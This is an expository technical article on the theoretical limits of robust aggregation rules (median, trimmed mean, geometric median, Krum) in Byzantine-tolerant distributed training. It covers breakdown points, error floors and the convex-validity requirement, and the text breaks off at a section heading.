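# Limits on robust averaging of corrupted inputs in high-dimensional learning

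## What is robust averaging, and in what ways can it fail?

Robust averaging is the problem of estimating the mean of a collection of vectors when some of them may be arbitrarily wrong. Statisticians have long studied it as robust mean estimation. In machine learning, it arises when many computers train one model together. The usual training method averages the vectors they send, and a single bad vector can move that average to any point. An aggregation rule is a function that combines the n received vectors into the one vector that updates the model. The plain mean is the simplest one. A robust rule keeps its output near the average of the uncorrupted vectors even when f of the n are corrupted and there is no indication of which ones.

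### One round of distributed training

A model is a long list of d numbers, called its parameters. Training lowers a loss, which measures how badly the model performs on some data. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one coordinate per parameter. It points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

In distributed gradient descent, a server holds the current parameters θ and n participants hold the data. The server opens a round by sending θ to everyone. Each participant computes the gradient on its own data and sends it back, and the server then takes one step against the average of what has arrived:

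θ(new) = θ − γ · (g₁ + … + gₙ) / n

Here g₁ to gₙ are the received gradients and γ, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The round then repeats, often many thousands of times. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, describe the standard defence as a change to this one line, with an aggregation rule F in place of the mean:

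θ(new) = θ − γ · F(g₁, …, gₙ)

Honest participants do not all send the same gradient. Each one usually computes its gradient from a random sample of its data, which adds noise. The data may also differ between participants, such as a children's hospital and a veterans' hospital, which is called heterogeneity. Heterogeneity makes the server's job harder because an honest participant with unusual data can look just like a corrupted one, as Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fixing by Mixing*.

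A participant that departs from the procedure is called Byzantine, after the "Byzantine generals" problem that Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed in 1982. Its vector is the corrupted input and can take any value.

### How one vector moves the mean

Take a model with only two parameters and five participants. Four of them are honest and send

A = (1, 1), B = (2, 1), C = (1, 3), D = (4, 3).

The first four participants' vectors average to (2, 2), which is the result the server should compute. Suppose the fifth participant sends E = (100, 100). The mean of all five vectors is then (21.6, 21.6), about 28 units from (2, 2).

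The fifth participant can set the mean to any target U by sending five times U minus the sum of the honest vectors, which here is (8, 8). For the target (−50, 0), it sends (−258, −8). For the target (−2, −2), the exact reverse of the honest average, it sends (−18, −18), and the server's update then increases the loss instead of reducing it. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that one corrupted input can force any output under any fixed weighted sum with non-zero weights. Unequal weights therefore don't help, and a defence has to use a rule that is not linear in its inputs.

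### Four replacements for the mean

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each coordinate separately. With E = (100, 100), the sorted first coordinates are 1, 1, 2, 4, 100 and the sorted second coordinates are 1, 1, 3, 3, 100, so the output is (2, 3), a vector that no participant sent.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also works one coordinate at a time, discarding the f largest and f smallest values and averaging the remaining n − 2f. With f = 1, it averages 1, 2 and 4 in the first coordinate and 1, 3 and 3 in the second, which gives (2.33, 2.33). *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) built training algorithms on both coordinate-wise rules.

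The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the inputs. Minimizing the sum of squared distances would instead give the plain mean. At the minimum, the unit vectors pointing from the output towards the inputs cancel out, so a remote input's direction affects the output but its distance hardly does. The output has no simple formula in general, but a numerical search on the five vectors gives about (2.14, 2.16). Moving E out to (1,000,000, 1,000,000) leaves both coordinates unchanged to two decimals.

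Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, which scores each input by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the input with the lowest score. In this example, each score uses two neighbours. A has B at squared distance 1 and C at squared distance 4, so it scores 5. B scores 6, C scores 9, D scores 17 and E scores more than 37,000, so Krum returns A = (1, 1). *Fixing by Mixing* analyses a slightly different version that counts the n − f nearest inputs including the input itself, which here means three neighbours. B then has the lowest score, and the output is (2, 1).

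Krum would fail without the restriction to near neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues considered the simpler rule that returns the input with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, and they showed that two colluding participants can defeat it. Suppose five honest inputs are at 0 on a line, one corrupted input is at 600 and a second is at 100. The input at 600 pulls the mean of all seven to 100, exactly where the second corrupted input sits. Because the mean is the point that minimises the sum of squared distances, the rule returns 100. Krum with f = 2 looks at only three neighbours of each input and returns 0.

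| Rule | Output on A to E | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (21.6, 21.6) | 27.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 3) | 1.00 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | (2.33, 2.33) | 0.47 |
| Geometric median | (2.14, 2.16) | 0.21 |
| Krum, two neighbours | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| Krum, three neighbours | (2, 1) | 1.00 |

The order of the rules in this table depends on the corrupted vector, which the corrupted participant chooses, so the table is not a general ranking. If the participant had sent the mild vector (0, 0), the plain mean would have been (1.6, 1.6), off by 0.57, while the trimmed mean would have been off by 0.75 and the coordinate-wise median by 1.41. Robust rules are useful because they limit the error in the worst case, but they also discard information, which can increase the error when the corruption is mild.

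### Unbounded error and unavoidable error

A single corrupted participant can make the error of the plain mean arbitrarily large. The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest corrupted share f/n at which this can happen, so the mean of five vectors has a breakdown point of one fifth. The trimmed mean that discards one value at each end tolerates one corrupted input but not two. If D as well as E is replaced by (100, 100), trimming removes only one of the two values of 100 in each coordinate, and the output jumps to more than 34 in each. The coordinate-wise median of five tolerates two corrupted inputs but not three. No rule can tolerate a corrupted share of one half or more.

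Below its breakdown point, a rule can still be wrong, but only by a limited amount. In the example, the honest first coordinates are 1, 1, 2 and 4, so adding a fifth value can place the median anywhere from 1 to 2. In the second coordinate, the range is 1 to 3. Whatever the corrupted participant sends, the median stays inside this small rectangle, but the participant can choose where. Sending (0, 0) makes the output (1, 1), a corner of the rectangle at distance 1.41 from the honest average.

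A different rule might reduce the median's error, but only down to the error floor, which is the smallest worst-case error that any rule can guarantee below the breakdown point. If a rule's worst-case error is well above the floor, a designer can look for a better rule. If it is already at the floor, only a change in the problem will help, such as fewer corrupted inputs or honest inputs that agree more closely.

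### Two measures of honest disagreement

The error of a robust average depends on how closely the honest inputs agree. If all honest vectors were identical and in the majority, the server could take the majority value and make no error. The more they scatter, the more easily a corrupted vector can pass as one of them. The two standard measures of scatter can differ greatly in high dimensions.

The total variance is the mean squared distance of the honest vectors from their average. In the example, the four squared distances are 2, 1, 2 and 5, so the total variance is 10/4 = 2.5. It also equals the sum of the variances of the coordinates, 1.5 + 1.0. These variances are the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix, so the total variance is the trace of that matrix.

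The largest directional variance is the variance of the vectors along the direction in which they vary most. The variance along a direction is the ordinary variance of the numbers obtained by projecting the vectors onto it. The largest such variance is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, also called its spectral norm. In the example, the direction of largest variance is about 32 degrees from the first axis, and the variance along it is 1.81.

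With two coordinates, 2.5 and 1.81 are not far apart. Now let the honest vectors carry independent noise with the same variance σ² in each of d coordinates. The total variance is a sum of d equal terms, so it is dσ². For the variance along a direction, take a vector v of length one with coordinates v₁ to v_d. The projection of the noise onto v has variance

v₁²σ² + … + v_d²σ² = σ²,

because the squares of the coordinates of a unit vector add up to one. Every direction gives the same σ², so the largest directional variance is σ² too, and the total variance is exactly d times as large.

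For a model with a million parameters and σ = 0.01, the total variance is 100 and the largest directional variance is 0.0001. A typical honest vector therefore lies about 10 units from the average, but only about 0.01 from it along any direction fixed in advance. These distances differ by a factor of √d, which is 1,000 here. A rule whose error scales with the larger distance protects much less well than one whose error scales with the smaller, even if both have the same constant factor.

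A factor of d is the largest possible difference, because the trace is the sum of the d eigenvalues and so lies between one and d times the largest. The two measures are equal when all the honest vectors lie on one line. The calculation above applies to the distribution that the noise comes from. The n − f honest vectors themselves can vary around their average in at most n − f − 1 independent directions, so the ratio measured on them cannot exceed n − f − 1, which is less than d when there are few participants.

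### The (f, κ)-robustness guarantee

With a measure of scatter in hand, one can state what a rule promises. Allouah and colleagues proposed the definition that Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, describe as the currently accepted one. Let S be any set of n − f of the inputs, a(S) their average and V(S) their total variance. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for all inputs x₁ to xₙ and every such S,

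‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − a(S)‖² ≤ κ · V(S).

In words, the squared distance between the output and the average of the honest inputs is at most κ times their total variance, no matter which n − f inputs are honest or what the other f contain. The number κ is called the robustness coefficient, and smaller values are better.

The bound must hold for every such S because the server cannot tell which inputs are honest. With E = (100, 100), the trimmed mean has a squared error of 0.22 if A, B, C and D are the honest four, and dividing by 2.5 gives a ratio of about 0.09. But A could be the corrupted input, and E could come from an honest participant with unusual data. For the set B, C, D, E, the same output gives a ratio of 0.33, because discarding E was then an error. A valid κ must be at least as large as the ratio for each of the five possible choices of S, and for every other placement of the five vectors.

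The definition also excludes a server that always outputs zero, which Yin and colleagues remark is immune to corrupted inputs but useless. Such a rule is not (f, κ)-robust for any κ, because when all honest vectors agree, V(S) is zero and the output must equal their common value, which may not be zero. The plain mean is not (f, κ)-robust for any finite κ either when f is at least one.

For five inputs with one corrupted, the formulas in *Fixing by Mixing* give a guaranteed κ of about 2.7 for the trimmed mean, 7.1 for the geometric and coordinate-wise medians, and 8 for Krum with three neighbours. These are upper bounds, and some are loose. Bareilles and colleagues define κ* as the smallest valid κ for a given rule, and their sharper analysis lowers Krum's bound here from 8 to about 7.8. The improvement is small, but it shows that the size of a published coefficient may depend on the method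 of proof as much as on the rule.

A more serious objection, raised in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), is that the total variance V(S) hides how the error depends on dimension, and that a guarantee in terms of the largest directional variance may be better by a factor of √d. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) uses this stricter guarantee and calls it "(f, κ)-robust averaging", a name easily confused with that of the total-variance guarantee. A rule with coefficient κ in the total-variance sense has a coefficient of at most d·κ in the stricter sense, which guarantees almost nothing for a large model. Better coefficients require other rules, such as spectral filtering, which looks for directions of suspiciously large variance.

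### What the adversary may know and do

All these guarantees assume a very strong opponent. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the corrupted participants know the aggregation rule, see the vectors that honest participants send, and plan together, as do Yin and colleagues. Few real attackers would see this much, and many faults involve no attacker. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues list hardware and software bugs, corrupted data and network delays alongside malice.

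Researchers make this assumption so that the designer does not have to guess how vectors will be corrupted. A bound that holds for every possible set of f corrupted vectors covers both a broken memory chip and a saboteur, and it still holds if someone publishes the server's code. It also does not rely on corrupted vectors looking odd, which matters because Yin and colleagues warn that moderate values can do significant damage and are hard to detect. However, the assumption is pessimistic. A lower bound proved under it describes the harm a well-informed attacker could cause, and random faults will usually do much less.

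Attacks also differ in what they corrupt. In a gradient attack, the participant sends any vector it likes. In data poisoning, the participant or somebody upstream tampers with the training examples, for instance by attaching false labels, and the participant may then compute its gradient correctly from bad data. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) lists false labels among the sources of bad gradients. Poisoning also threatens training on a single machine, where nobody exchanges gradients. Bareilles and colleagues cite work suggesting that the two kinds of attack are equivalent, but the models count corruption differently. If at most f participants hold poisoned data, their gradients count as at most f corrupted inputs, and a robust rule's guarantee covers them. If someone slips a few bad examples into every participant's data,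 all n gradients are slightly corrupted and the guarantee doesn't apply, because it requires n − f clean ones. A lower bound that relies on arbitrary vectors applies to poisoning only where bad data can produce the vectors used in the proof.

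## What share of corrupted inputs can any rule survive, and what error must remain?

No aggregation rule can limit the error once half of the inputs are corrupted, and even when fewer are corrupted, some error always remains. Both facts follow from a two-scenario argument, which constructs one set of inputs that is compatible with two different honest groups. The server receives the same vectors in both scenarios and has to give the same output, so it is wrong in at least one of them, regardless of its algorithm or computing power.

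### Two equal clusters

No rule can bound its error when half of the inputs are corrupted. For example, if ten inputs lie on a line, five at 0 and five at L, the right output is either 0 or L, depending on which five are honest. Any output is at least L/2 away from one of these answers, and the adversary can make L arbitrarily large. When f of the n inputs are corrupted and f is more than n/2, the adversary needs only n − f of its vectors to build a second cluster as large as the honest one, and it can place the rest anywhere.

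The honest inputs agree perfectly in both scenarios, so disagreement among them does not cause this failure. Their total variance is zero, so (f, κ)-robustness would require the output to equal both 0 and L. *Fixing by Mixing* uses this argument to prove that no finite κ exists unless n > 2f.

Statisticians define the breakdown point slightly differently, as the smallest fraction of points in a fixed sample that must be replaced to move the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. A rule that always outputs zero never breaks down in this sense, because no replacement changes its output. The classical theorem therefore covers only translation-equivariant rules, for which adding a vector t to every input adds t to the output. The mean, both medians, the trimmed mean and Krum all have this property. Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw (1991), in *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators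 of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices*, show that the breakdown point of such a rule is at most ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. The limit is 5/10 for ten inputs and 3/5 for five. Rousseeuw (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, traces the bound to David Donoho's 1982 work and notes that it is sharp.

Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, give a general proof that covers many other estimation problems too. For ten vectors x₁ to x₁₀, it comes down to shifting the last five by t:

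Y = (x₁, …, x₅, x₆ + t, …, x₁₀ + t).

Y differs from the original sample in five places. Now subtract t from all ten vectors of Y:

Y − t = (x₁ − t, …, x₅ − t, x₆, …, x₁₀).

This sample also differs from the original in only five places. By equivariance, the outputs on Y and Y − t are exactly ‖t‖ apart, so at least one is ‖t‖/2 or more from the output on the original sample. The adversary can make t as long as it wants, so replacing five of the ten inputs can move the rule's output arbitrarily far.

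Knowing the range of possible answers or having some trusted inputs can lift the one-half limit. Davies and Gather note that a server that knows the range can reach a breakdown point of 1 by keeping its output inside it. The error is then bounded, but the bound may be as wide as the range. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) studies inputs with different, known probabilities of corruption. Estimation is impossible in general if every probability is at least one half, but a few inputs known to be clean can make a much larger and mostly corrupted set usable.

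### A rule that reaches one half in every dimension

The geometric median tolerates any share of corrupted inputs below one half. Davies and Gather list it as a rule that attains the bound, and *Fixing by Mixing* proves this in a few lines.

Let y be the geometric median and a the average of the n − f honest inputs. By the triangle inequality, each honest input xᵢ is at least ‖y − a‖ − ‖xᵢ − a‖ away from y, and each corrupted one is at least ‖xᵢ − a‖ − ‖y − a‖ away. Add up these n inequalities. The term ‖y − a‖ appears n − f times with a plus sign and f times with a minus sign, which leaves n − 2f copies. Because y minimizes the sum of distances, that sum is no larger at y than at a. The distances from a to the corrupted inputs then appear on both sides and cancel, and what remains is

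(n − 2f) · ‖y − a‖ ≤ 2 · (sum of the honest inputs' distances from a).

The right-hand side does not depend on the corrupted inputs. For the honest vectors A to D of the earlier example, the distances from their average (2, 2) add up to 6.06. The geometric median is therefore at most 2 × 6.06 / 3 = 4.04 from (2, 2), whatever the fifth participant sends. The argument holds for any number of coordinates, so the breakdown point is one half even with two billion parameters.

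Dimension matters only if the designer requires more than translation equivariance. The geometric median depends on the units of each coordinate, so multiplying one coordinate of the inputs by ten does not simply multiply that coordinate of the output by ten. The output of an affine-equivariant rule follows every linear change of coordinates, including stretching and shearing. Davies and Gather note that in d dimensions, there are samples for which no affine-equivariant rule has a breakdown point above 1/(d + 1). *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) constructs an affine-equivariant generalization of the median whose breakdown point is at least 1/(d + 1) and can be as high as one third when the data are symmetric.

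If a model has at least as many parameters (d) as participants (n), an affine-equivariant rule that ignores the order of its inputs cannot survive even one corrupted input. When n ≤ d + 1 and the inputs are in general position, for any two inputs there is an affine map that swaps them and leaves the others in place. A swap does not change the set of inputs, so the rule must return a point that all these maps leave fixed. The only such point is the plain mean, which one corrupted input can move anywhere.

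### The error that remains below one half

For the case where fewer than half of the inputs are corrupted, *Fixing by Mixing* derives the error floor from a simple set of inputs, where n − f are 0 and the other f are 1.

If the honest inputs are the zeros, their total variance is zero, so the output must be exactly 0. But the ones could also be honest. The honest group would then contain all f ones and n − 2f of the zeros, and the other f zeros would be corrupted. The honest average would be f/(n − f), so the output 0 would be wrong by that amount.

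To obtain a bound on κ, compare this error with the total variance of the second honest group. A set of zeros and ones in which a share p are ones has variance p(1 − p). Here p = f/(n − f), so the variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared error by it gives

κ ≥ [f² / (n − f)²] / [f(n − 2f) / (n − f)²] = f / (n − 2f).

For ten inputs, the numbers are as follows.

| Corrupted inputs f (n = 10) | Unavoidable error | Total variance of the honest group | Smallest possible κ |
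|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 2 |

Doubling f from 2 to 4 multiplies the floor by six, and the floor rises steeply as the corrupted share nears one half. With n = 101 and f = 50, the honest group may consist of fifty ones and a single zero, with an average of 0.98 and very little variance, yet the rule must output 0. The smallest possible κ is then 50. Farhadkhani and colleagues had earlier measured the error against the diameter of the honest inputs, the largest distance between any two of them. The diameter here is 1, so their floor is f/(n − f), shown in the second column of the table, which stays below 1 up to the breakdown point. The steep rise of κ therefore comes mostly from the shrinking honest variance, since the error never exceeds the distance between the clusters.

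The proof arguably relies on a technicality in the definition, which allows no error when the honest variance is zero and so forces the rule to output exactly 0. A designer who knew roughly how much honest inputs scatter could accept a small error in that scenario and output something between 0 and f/(n − f), which would halve the worst error.

A symmetric set of inputs, with f at −1, n − 2f at 0 and f at 1, shows that knowing the variance in advance does not lower the minimum error. The corrupted inputs may be those at −1 or those at 1, so the honest average is either f/(n − f) or −f/(n − f). The honest variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)² in both scenarios, as before. Any output is at least f/(n − f) from one of the two averages, so the worst-case ratio of squared error to variance is again at least f/(n − 2f). With ten inputs and f = 2, for example, the honest average is 0.25 or −0.25, and the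 server's best output is 0, which is wrong by 0.25 in either scenario.

### How close the standard rules come

*Fixing by Mixing* also proves upper bounds on κ for the four standard rules. They are easiest to compare when written in terms of r = f/(n − 2f), the lower bound on κ. The bound for Krum applies to that paper's version of the rule.

| Rule | Proved upper bound on κ | n = 10, f = 2 | n = 10, f = 3 | n = 10, f = 4 | n = 1,000, f = 10 |
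|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for every rule | r | 0.33 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 2.67 | 7.88 | 36 | 0.06 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 8 | 10.5 | 18 | 6.06 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 7.11 | 12.25 | 36 | 4.08 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 7.11 | 12.25 | 36 | 4.08 |

When the corrupted share is small, only the trimmed mean has a bound of the same order of magnitude as the floor. That bound shrinks in proportion to f/n, while the other three bounds never fall below 4 or 6.

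The reason is that the adversary can affect only a few terms. In each coordinate, the trimmed mean differs from the honest average because it keeps at most f corrupted values and leaves out at most 2f honest ones. Any corrupted value that survives the trimming lies between two discarded honest values, so it is no further from the honest average than the more distant of the two. The error is thus a sum of at most 3f terms divided by n − 2f. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this sum is at most 3f times the sum of the squared terms, and the sum of the squared terms is at most twice the sum of the honest squared deviations. This gives κ ≤ 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)², the expression in the table.

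*Fixing by Mixing* gives an example showing that no tighter proof could shrink the constants for the other three rules to zero. Take 100 honest inputs, 50 at −1 and 50 at 1, and one corrupted input at 1. The honest average is 0 and the variance is 1. Since 51 of the 101 inputs are at 1, both medians and Krum output 1. The ratio is therefore 1, while the floor for n = 101 and f = 1 is 1/99. On the same inputs, the trimmed mean drops one value at each end and outputs 1/99. In general, κ is at least 1/3 for both medians and Krum, however small the corrupted share, but this bound does not apply to other rules.

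Krum's bound drops below the trimmed mean's once more than a third of the inputs are corrupted, because r then exceeds 1. Using the trimmed mean up to one third and Krum beyond it keeps κ to at most 12 times the floor f/(n − 2f) at every corrupted share below one half. So when error is measured against total variance, no rule can improve on this combination by more than a factor of 12.

The medians and Krum can also be improved. *Fixing by Mixing* adds a step before aggregation that replaces each input with the average of its n − f nearest inputs, itself included. If the aggregation rule alone has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). With 10 corrupted inputs in 1,000, the bound for the geometric median falls from 4.08 to 0.41. With 2 in 10, the formula gives 16.2, worse than the 7.11 without mixing. The theorem therefore shows that mixing helps when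 corruption is rare, but it doesn't show a benefit for small groups with a large corrupted share.

### When the honest inputs follow a known kind of distribution

So far, the honest inputs could be any vectors, and the target was their average. In statistics, the honest inputs are usually random draws from a distribution, and the target is the distribution's true mean. Even a very large number of inputs doesn't eliminate the error from corruption, because the number of corrupted inputs grows in proportion to the number of honest ones.

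In the simplest version of this setting, each input is corrupted with probability ε. The two-scenario argument requires two honest distributions with different means that the adversary can make look identical. The largest possible gap between those means depends on what the designer may assume about the distributions.

Suppose that the honest inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and consider two such bell curves, centred at −δ and at δ. If the left curve is the honest one, the adversary places its inputs on the right, where the other curve is higher, and fills in the difference. If the right curve is honest, it does the same on the left. In both scenarios, the server sees the upper outline of the two overlapping curves and cannot do better than to output 0. The adversary has just enough corrupted inputs for this when

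Φ(δ/σ) = 1 / (2(1 − ε)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. For small ε, the solution is δ ≈ 1.25εσ. One per cent corruption forces an error of about 0.013σ, and ten per cent forces 0.14σ.

In one dimension, the ordinary median achieves exactly this. Its error is largest when all corrupted inputs lie far to one side. With very many inputs, the median is then the point t below which honest inputs make up half of the total, so (1 − ε)Φ(t/σ) = 1/2, the same equation as for δ. No rule beats the median here, although the trimmed mean does much better when honest inputs are split between −1 and 1.

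For Gaussian inputs in d dimensions with unit variance in every direction, Chaudhuri and colleagues state that the best possible squared error is of order d/n + ε². The d/n term is ordinary sampling error, which is present even without an adversary and shrinks as the number of inputs n grows. The ε² term comes from a two-scenario argument and does not shrink with more inputs.

The floor is much higher if the designer knows only that the variance is at most σ². Consider these two distributions:

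- All honest inputs are at 0.
- An honest input is at 0 with probability 1 − ε and at σ/√ε with probability ε.

Suppose each honest input is σ/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The mean is ε · σ/√ε = σ√ε, and the variance is ε(1 − ε) · σ²/ε = (1 − ε)σ², which is within the limit of σ². If the adversary does nothing, the server receives inputs with this distribution. If all honest inputs are instead 0, the adversary can produce the same distribution by sending σ/√ε whenever it controls an input. The true means in the two cases are σ√ε apart, so every rule has an error of at least σ√ε/2 in one of them.

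With one per cent corruption and σ = 1, the remote value is 10 and the means are 0 and 0.1. The server has to decide whether to keep the one per cent of inputs that lie ten standard deviations out. Under a Gaussian assumption, it can discard them, because honest inputs practically never fall that far from the mean. When only the variance is bounded, the remote inputs may be honest and may account for the entire mean of 0.1.

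Placing remote values on both sides, as in the symmetric construction for κ, raises the floor to σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)). This is σ times the square root of the κ bound f/(n − 2f) with f = εn, so the κ bound and the √ε floor are the same limit in two settings. The next table compares this floor with the Gaussian floor.

| Corrupted share ε | Least error, Gaussian inputs | Least error, variance at most σ² |
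|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0013σ | 0.032σ |
| 1% | 0.013σ | 0.10σ |
| 10% | 0.14σ | 0.35σ |

Reducing the corrupted share from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent cuts the Gaussian floor by a factor of about 110, but the bounded-variance floor by a factor of only 11. Assumptions about the honest inputs therefore matter most when corruption is rare.

A known limit on the size of the inputs also makes the error proportional to ε again. If every honest input is either −r or r, the inputs are like flips of a possibly biased coin. The adversary can make a slightly biased coin look fair, which hides a mean of up to rε/(1 − ε) in either direction. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that averaging achieves a squared error of order r²ε², plus sampling error, for distributions inside a ball of radius r. The plain mean fails when corrupted inputs can be arbitrary, but a corrupted vector that has to stay inside the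 ball can move the average only a little.

Which error floor applies to training depends on how the gradients are distributed. Farhadkhani and colleagues criticize earlier analyses for assuming particular gradient distributions, or absolute bounds on the noise, that often fail in practice. Theirs assumes only that gradients are unbiased and have bounded variance, and a designer who assumes only this should plan for the √ε floor. Differences between the honest participants' data can also lower the share of corruption that training tolerates.

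### Why one dimension is enough

Every construction above places its inputs on a line. Each extends to a model with d parameters if the same numbers go in the first coordinate and zeros in all the others. A rule could return a vector off the line, but that would be further from both candidate averages than its projection onto the line, so the rule's error in the two scenarios cannot fall below the one-dimensional floor. The one-half limit, the bound κ ≥ f/(n − 2f) and the ε and √ε floors therefore hold for every d, and for both measures of honest scatter, which coincide on a line.

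The upper bounds relative to total variance do not depend on d either. A coordinate-wise rule's squared error is the sum of its squared errors in each coordinate, and the total variance is the sum of the coordinates' variances, so a value of κ that is valid in one dimension is valid in all. Farhadkhani and colleagues had published coefficients for the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean that could grow with √d, but *Fixing by Mixing* later removed this growth with a new analysis of the same rules. The floor therefore stays within a factor of 12 of f/(n − 2f) relative to total variance, however many parameters the model has. If error is measured against the largest directional variance instead, the same upper bounds leave a gap of up to a factor of d, and inputs on a single line cannot show how much of it is unavoidable.

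## Why does keeping the output among the honest inputs require so many participants?

Some designers want the output to be close to the honest average and also to lie in the convex hull of the honest inputs, a requirement called convex validity. The convex hull of a set of points contains all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. For three points in a plane, it is the triangle with those corners. No rule can meet this requirement for all inputs unless n is greater than (d + 1)f, so the number of participants has to grow with the number of parameters. The limit applies only to rules that must satisfy convex validity. The geometric median does not satisfy it, and its error stays bounded as long as fewer than half the inputs are corrupted.

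Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, justify requiring the output to lie in the convex hull of the honest inputs with optimization problems whose permitted solutions form a convex set. If every honest participant proposes a permitted solution, every point in the hull is permitted too. The coordinate-wise median lacks this guarantee. Suppose three honest participants send the probability vectors (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), and a corrupted one sends (0, 0, 0). The coordinate-wise median is (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which adds up to one half, so it is not a probability vector. Any linear inequality that holds for all honest inputs also holds throughout their hull. For example, if every honest gradient has a positive component along some direction, so does every point in the hull.

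### The safe area

The server cannot identify the honest inputs, so its output has to lie in the convex hull of every group of n − f inputs. The intersection of all these hulls is the safe area. If it is empty, any output lies outside the hull of at least one group, and that group may be the honest one.

Three inputs in a plane are too few to tolerate one corrupted input. If they are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the hulls of the three pairs are the sides of a triangle, and no point lies on all three sides. Adding a fourth input anywhere in the plane makes the safe area non-empty. If the four inputs are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, its diagonals cross at a point that belongs to all four triangles formed by groups of three inputs. Otherwise, one input lies in the triangle formed by the other three, so it belongs to all four hulls.

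For the five vectors A to E in the earlier example, the safe area is a thin pentagon stretching from about (1.7, 1.6) to (4, 3). The honest average (2, 2) and the trimmed mean (2.33, 2.33) both lie on its edge. The coordinate-wise median (2, 3) lies outside because, if C were the corrupted input, the honest vectors A, B, D and E would all be on or below the line through A and E, and (2, 3) is above it. The geometric median also lies outside, by about 0.02.

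### Why the number grows with dimension

Vaidya and Garg prove that d + 1 inputs are too few in d dimensions when one may be corrupted. Suppose the inputs are the zero vector and, for each coordinate, the vector with 1 in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Any one of them could be corrupted, so the output must lie in the convex hull of the others, whichever one is left out. If the vector with 1 in coordinate k is left out, all the remaining inputs have 0 there, so the output must too. This holds for every k, so the output must be the zero vector. But if the zero vector is left out, the coordinates of each remaining input add up to 1, and so do those of every point in their hull, so the output cannot be the zero vector. With f copies of each input, the same argument shows that (d + 1)f participants are too few to tolerate f corrupted ones.

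With (d + 1)f + 1 participants, the safe area is never empty. Vaidya and Garg derive this from a theorem by Tverberg, but a shorter proof uses Helly's theorem: if every d + 1 of finitely many closed and bounded convex sets in d dimensions have a point in common, then all of them do. Any d + 1 groups of n − f inputs together leave out at most (d + 1)f inputs, because each group leaves out f. If n is larger than that, at least one input belongs to all d + 1 groups and hence to all their hulls. The hulls of all groups of n − f inputs therefore share a point, which lies in the safe area.

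In one dimension, the condition is n > 2f, the familiar requirement that fewer than half the inputs be corrupted. For a model with a billion parameters and one corrupted input, it requires at least 1,000,000,002 participants. Ten corrupted inputs would require more than ten billion, which exceeds the world's population. For a model of this size, the corrupted share must be below one in a billion. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) treats the safe area as only of theoretical interest for this reason.

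The problem also arises with ordinary inputs. Suppose n is at most d + 1 and the inputs are in general position, as noisy gradients practically always are. Each point in their hull is then a weighted average of the inputs with exactly one possible set of weights, and it lies in the hull of a group that leaves out input i only if input i has zero weight. A point in the safe area would need zero weight on every input, which is impossible because the weights must add up to one. With no more participants than parameters, the safe area is therefore empty in practically every round.

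These counts apply when a server receives all the vectors. Vaidya and Garg study participants who exchange vectors directly, so they also need n > 3f to agree on what each of them sent. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, the requirement rises to n > (d + 2)f, because nobody can tell a slow participant from a silent one.

### Coming close to the hull

Xiang and Vaidya (2016), in *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus*, asked whether a weaker requirement would need fewer participants. Allowing the output to lie a fixed distance outside the hull does not help, because the adversary can scale up the example above until that distance is negligible. They also considered requiring only that the output lie in the hull of the honest inputs when both are projected onto any two coordinates. In three or more dimensions, this still takes more than (d + 1)f participants.

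Fewer participants can be enough if the permitted distance grows with the spread of the honest inputs. Let D be the largest distance between two honest inputs. With one corrupted input and between 4 and d + 1 participants, Xiang and Vaidya prove that the server can always find a point less than D/(n − 2) from the honest hull. With 100 participants, this is about one per cent of D, however many parameters the model has. In the triangle above, the best point is the centre of the inscribed circle, 0.29 from each side. For several corrupted inputs, they prove a similar bound only when n is exactly (d + 1)f.

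Almost all of the billion participants would therefore be needed only to close the small remaining gap between the output and the hull. But an output near the hull may be far from the honest average, because the hull can be large.

### Centerpoints and the Tukey median

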